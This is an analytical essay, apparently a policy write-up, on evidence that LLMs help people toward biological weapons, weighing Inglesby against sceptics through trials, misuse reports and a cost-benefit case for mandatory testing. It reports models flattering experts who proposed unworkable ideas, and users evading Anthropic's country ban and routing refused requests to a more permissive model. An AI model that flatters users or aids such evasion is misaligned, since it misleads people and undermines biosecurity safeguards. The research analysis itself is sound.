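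Anthropic's result is much stronger evidence of uplift than the virology scores, because it came from a trial that compared people with and without a model. The difference was also far larger than RAND or OpenAI had found a year earlier. But the trial was small, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a better plan on paper might still fail in a laboratory. OpenAI's warning and Inglesby's were both forecasts.

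### Since April 2025

The TIME interview has Inglesby's latest direct comments on this question that are easy to find, though he may have made later ones. The interview predates most of the models now in use. AI has kept its lead on this kind of test. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) reported in *Biosecurity Strategy* in October that models outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* on 5 February 2026, is the latest dated publication known to carry Inglesby's name. He is one of its twelve authors. The paper addresses the data that developers use to train biological models, not whether a chatbot helps a beginner, and notes rapid progress in combining those models with general-purpose reasoning models and agents. Pannu, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*,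 2026) that the concern behind the proposal was not the standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude. She worried that others could take a biological model whose developers had left out dangerous data and add that data from the internet.

Pannu's remark to Axios explains the purpose of the data proposal and does not mean that she considers chatbots harmless. Two months earlier, in congressional testimony that she described as her own opinion, she said that uplift from LLMs "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack". She was defining uplift in biosecurity and did not say how many people it would add. She also said that the risks from biological models were relatively neglected, and that AI agents were making these models easier for non-experts to use. Federal law still did not require companies to report the results of their safety tests.

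Hopkins drew a similar distinction in August 2025, writing that LLMs generally increase the number of people who could carry out an attack, while some biological models could also make the worst attack more harmful. An LLM could "perhaps" give someone the steps to make a known pathogen for which medicines or vaccines exist, whereas a biological model could create a pathogen that evades those medicines or vaccines. Hopkins stated the effect of LLMs on the number of attackers more firmly than Inglesby has in his known remarks.

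Moritz Hanke, another colleague of Inglesby's, commented on chatbot answers in April 2026. Scientists had given *The New York Times* more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed biological attacks, and the newspaper showed them to seven experts. Hanke called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic", according to the newspaper's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). His remark was about the quality of the ideas, not whether a beginner could have carried them out or found them elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but told the newspaper that he was concerned about experienced people using AI, much as Inglesby had been in 2024.

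## Where does Inglesby part from the sceptics?

Palacios's doubt about amateurs is part of a larger sceptical case, which rests on the poor quality of the evidence and on the history of weapons programmes. Inglesby accepts much of that case, but he disagrees with the sceptics about what to expect from newer models and what governments should do in the meantime.

### The sceptical case

In December 2024, thirteen researchers reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They examined two claims: that LLMs help attackers find information and make plans, and that biological design tools help them create new agents. They found the research young, often speculative and weak in its methods, and concluded that the models of the day posed no immediate risk. (Four of the thirteen worked at Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models and would have to follow any rules.)

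Their main argument is that an attacker has to complete a series of steps: get from an idea to a biological design, turn the design into something living, grow and test it, and then release it. Experiments with chatbots had covered information and planning, which come early. The reviewers knew of no study that connected better information with success at the later steps.

Suppose, for example, that a trainee at a vaccine factory must get five steps right in a row to produce a batch, and has a 20% chance at each. The overall chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. A chatbot that raises the chance at the first step to 80% makes success four times as likely, but the overall chance is still only about 1 in 780.

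Whether that fourfold rise matters depends on how many people are trying. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID response, asked in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* how likely it was that nobody would succeed within five years, given the number of people now doing such work. But few people seem to attempt biological attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that fewer than a couple of dozen are on record. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge stops people. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, so many people already have advanced training and do no harm with it.

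Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, makes the historical argument, drawing on interviews she and a colleague held with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She described their findings in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. One Soviet laboratory recruited leading civilian virologists, who needed about five years to become competent at the new work even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades. Skill with one agent transferred poorly to another, so groups that switched agents had to start again. Secrecy made this harder, because the leaders of covert programmes stopped their scientists from talking freely and promoted loyal people over competent ones.

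She expects new technology to remove less of this barrier than people assume. Tools create new faults, and only an experienced user can tell whether the tool or the technique is to blame. Libya and Iraq bought centrifuges for enriching uranium but left them in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. She similarly argued in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that people who need a chatbot's help won't know when its advice is bad.

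### What Inglesby accepts

Inglesby and his co-authors accepted that the RAND and OpenAI studies found no significant effect. In late 2024, he said untrained people were not his main concern because laboratory skill is needed, which is also the sceptics' reason. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer also considered sophisticated attackers a greater danger than novices. Inglesby has also asked for better measurement since his 2023 testimony.

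The sceptics don't rule out future danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* says it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility, and calls for continual assessment of new models. It asks policymakers to support well-controlled experiments and better theories of how AI could lead to physical harm, instead of mandating tests that lack scientific validity.

They also wanted attention to go to models built or trained for biology rather than to every general-purpose model. Inglesby's 2024 *Science* article took a similar position, proposing compulsory testing only for a narrow class of biological models. In April 2025 he went well beyond that and called for each new LLM to be evaluated.

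Inglesby and the sceptics still disagree about what can be inferred about the next model from a null result on an old one, how fast skill barriers are falling, and whether governments should require testing before anyone has shown harm.

### What does an old result say about a new model?

Inglesby and his co-authors refused to treat the early studies as predictive. The sceptical reviewers also accepted that the findings might not hold in future, but they put the burden of proof on those who expect a change, quoting Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The samples in the early studies did not justify the reviewers' conclusion that access to LLMs "does not meaningfully increase" the risk, because the studies could have missed a moderate effect.

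A much better experiment ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, without instruction, they worked through five laboratory tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus, using a benign agent. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the result than they were in the RAND exercise. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model.

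Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In a companion survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted 27% and 12%. The result favours the sceptics, at least for the models of mid-2025. Those models included o3, which had outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test a few months earlier. A model's high score on a written test therefore did not guarantee that a novice using it could finish the work.

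The trial could have missed a moderate effect because so few people finished. If LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, taking the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. More people succeeded with an LLM on four of the five tasks, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests some help. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the main one, so it deserves the same caution as the rise in OpenAI's experts' scores. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a dramatic effect unlikely for those models and users.

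Why the novices failed matters greatly for predicting what newer models will do. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials or method. Models from 2026 did better.

This finding supports Ouagrham-Gormley on one point, since the novices often couldn't recognise bad advice. But it also means that tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle, because wrong information held people back too. Developers can correct wrong information, and to some extent already have. Inglesby has the better argument here, because a null result from 2025 is weak evidence about a model from late 2026. That doesn't show that the newer models would get more novices to the end. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in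 2026 that should help to answer that question.

### How fast are skill barriers falling?

Brent and McKelvey made the most direct attack on the tacit-knowledge argument in a RAND paper in December 2025. They began with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive without formal expertise, and argued that much of what such a project needs can be put into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus and judged the guidance accurate. McKelvey had written the 2024 *Nature* comment with Inglesby, but Inglesby is not an author of the RAND paper and is not known to have cited it. Brent and McKelvey were also more alarmed about the 2024 models than Inglesby was at the time.

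The explosive is a weak analogy, because Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is about living organisms, which change with their surroundings and with how people handle them. People also need more than accurate instructions. In Active Site's trial, novices had newer models than the three in the RAND paper, and very few finished. For those newer models, the results support Ouagrham-Gormley's argument over Brent and McKelvey's.

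Another result from the trial weakens her position. The organisers had expected one task to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the LLM group completed it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Some tacit knowledge therefore seems easier to acquire than the history of weapons programmes suggests, at least for people with eight weeks, an equipped laboratory and YouTube, which both groups rated their most helpful resource.

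Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further, arguing that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard. That may be true, but it is mostly an argument about biology, and if the barrier was already low for people using the internet, the low barrier is not uplift from AI.

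Ouagrham-Gormley also doubted that a machine could judge whether cells look healthy, which experienced scientists do by eye. In the trial, 60% of the LLM group uploaded images for the models to analyse, and those who uploaded more did no better on the task the organisers had expected to be hard. This supports her only slightly, since people whose work was going badly may have uploaded more.

Novices gain far more from LLMs when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that LLM access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a set of biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with an LLM, above the virologists' average, and 5.1% without one. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper for one test, and the advantage disappeared on that test. They suspected that this had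 turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of the LLMs' value on that kind of task lay in finding the right source.

These results favour Inglesby's forecast that people with less training would be able to do more, but only for work done on a computer. Even there, people miss much of what the models could offer. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test without a human partner, about twice what novices achieved with LLMs, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

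The barrier to using biological design tools may be falling faster. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can carry out some design workflows themselves, whereas earlier chatbots could only explain the steps. In 2025, Inglesby and his co-authors predicted that LLMs would make these tools accessible to less experienced researchers.

### What do trained people gain?

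Inglesby's main concern in 2024 was people who already had laboratory skills, but nobody seems to have published a trial of how much LLMs help such people in a laboratory. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of protocols written by biologists with doctorates, some of whom used its Mythos and Opus models while others had only the internet. Those with the models worked much faster and wrote better protocols, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, but every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail in a real experiment. Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

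The gain in speed and quality supports Inglesby's view that AI helps skilled people, unlike OpenAI's 2024 experiment, in which experts gained little. The errors support Ouagrham-Gormley and suggest that her point about bad advice applies to some experts as well as to novices. But a written protocol allows only one attempt, whereas a skilled person in a laboratory would see the experiment fail and could look for the cause, perhaps with a model's help. No published trial has measured how often that works.

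Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used its models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Several of the scientists had links to state programmes, and all had got round Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm.

The amount of help varied widely. In one case, Anthropic's filters confined a researcher to its weakest models for several weeks, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Two more projects went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, and these scientists were working on new compounds. In the remaining case, the operators of a platform serving dozens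 of researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operators were back within days.

The cases fit Inglesby's 2024 concern about skilled people and governments better than the image of a lone amateur. They are poor evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic said the cases did not show an imminent biological threat. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told the physician Céline Gounder that it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a weapons programme, and that scientists might evade the restrictions just to get the best tools for their careers (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*).

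Inglesby also credited Anthropic with catching the attempts in these cases and publishing them, but said the bad news was that these efforts were "voluntary". He considered it more serious that no US government policy required developers of frontier or biological models to assess them for national security risks. In the passage Gounder quotes, he did not say how much Claude had helped the scientists.

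### Should testing wait for proof of harm?

Inglesby wants testing to be compulsory before anyone has shown that a model causes harm. The best argument for this rests on unequal stakes. An unnecessary test wastes some money and time, whereas a missing test could, in the worst case, contribute to a pandemic, and an open release is permanent. Let p be the probability that a model would lead to a catastrophe if nobody tested it, q the share of that risk that testing would remove, L the loss from the catastrophe, and C the full cost of testing. Testing is then worth requiring if

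p × q × L > C

To use invented numbers, if a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a test costs $20 million, and testing would remove half the risk, the requirement pays for itself whenever p is above 4 in a million. Someone who thinks the sceptics are very probably right could still support the requirement. Inglesby has not published a calculation like this, but his 2023 testimony contains its main elements.

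The sceptics can dispute every term except L. A bad test removes little risk, so q may be close to zero, and a model that passes one may give false reassurance. This supports the objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* to mandating assessments of doubtful validity. The paper also criticises rules triggered by computing power, like the one in Inglesby's *Science* article, because small models can outperform larger ones and developers can easily manipulate the definition of a biological model.

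C also includes much more than the price of a test. Inglesby's 2023 proposal covered universities and individuals, who have far less money for compliance than Anthropic or Google. If a failed test leads to restrictions, legitimate scientists may lose access to a useful model, and outside researchers may lose the chance to inspect and adapt an open one. Anthropic's safeguards already restrict a wide range of biology questions with peaceful uses in its strongest generally available models. The company now favours giving verified users special access, which would help established laboratories more than scientists without a well-known institution. The sceptical review does not quantify such losses, so it is hard to say how far they would shift the balance.

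As for p, uplift in a laboratory does not translate directly into attacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. As the chain argument would suggest, that increase is much less than fivefold, but a doubling would still be very serious if the outbreak could become a pandemic.

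The formula can also justify almost any rule, including rules against useful research, if L is large enough, even when p is tiny and poorly supported. The money and political effort spent on such rules might do more good elsewhere. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that governments should concentrate on stopping would-be attackers from acquiring expertise and from combining the stages of a weapons project, instead of regulating each new technology by default. Inglesby would probably reply that governments can do both, since he has asked for synthesis screening alongside testing.

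The argument from unequal stakes works well for compulsory testing and disclosure, which impose a relatively small burden and produce the evidence that the sceptics say is missing. It is weaker as a case for blocking a release, because the burden is much greater and the quality of the test matters more. Good tests are also slow. In the six months that Active Site took to publish its results, developers released four new frontier models with better biological capabilities. Requiring a laboratory trial like Active Site's before every release would cause long delays. Written tests are quick, but they proved a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory. Inglesby told TIME that every new LLM should be evaluated before release, but he left open which kind of evaluation would be enough.
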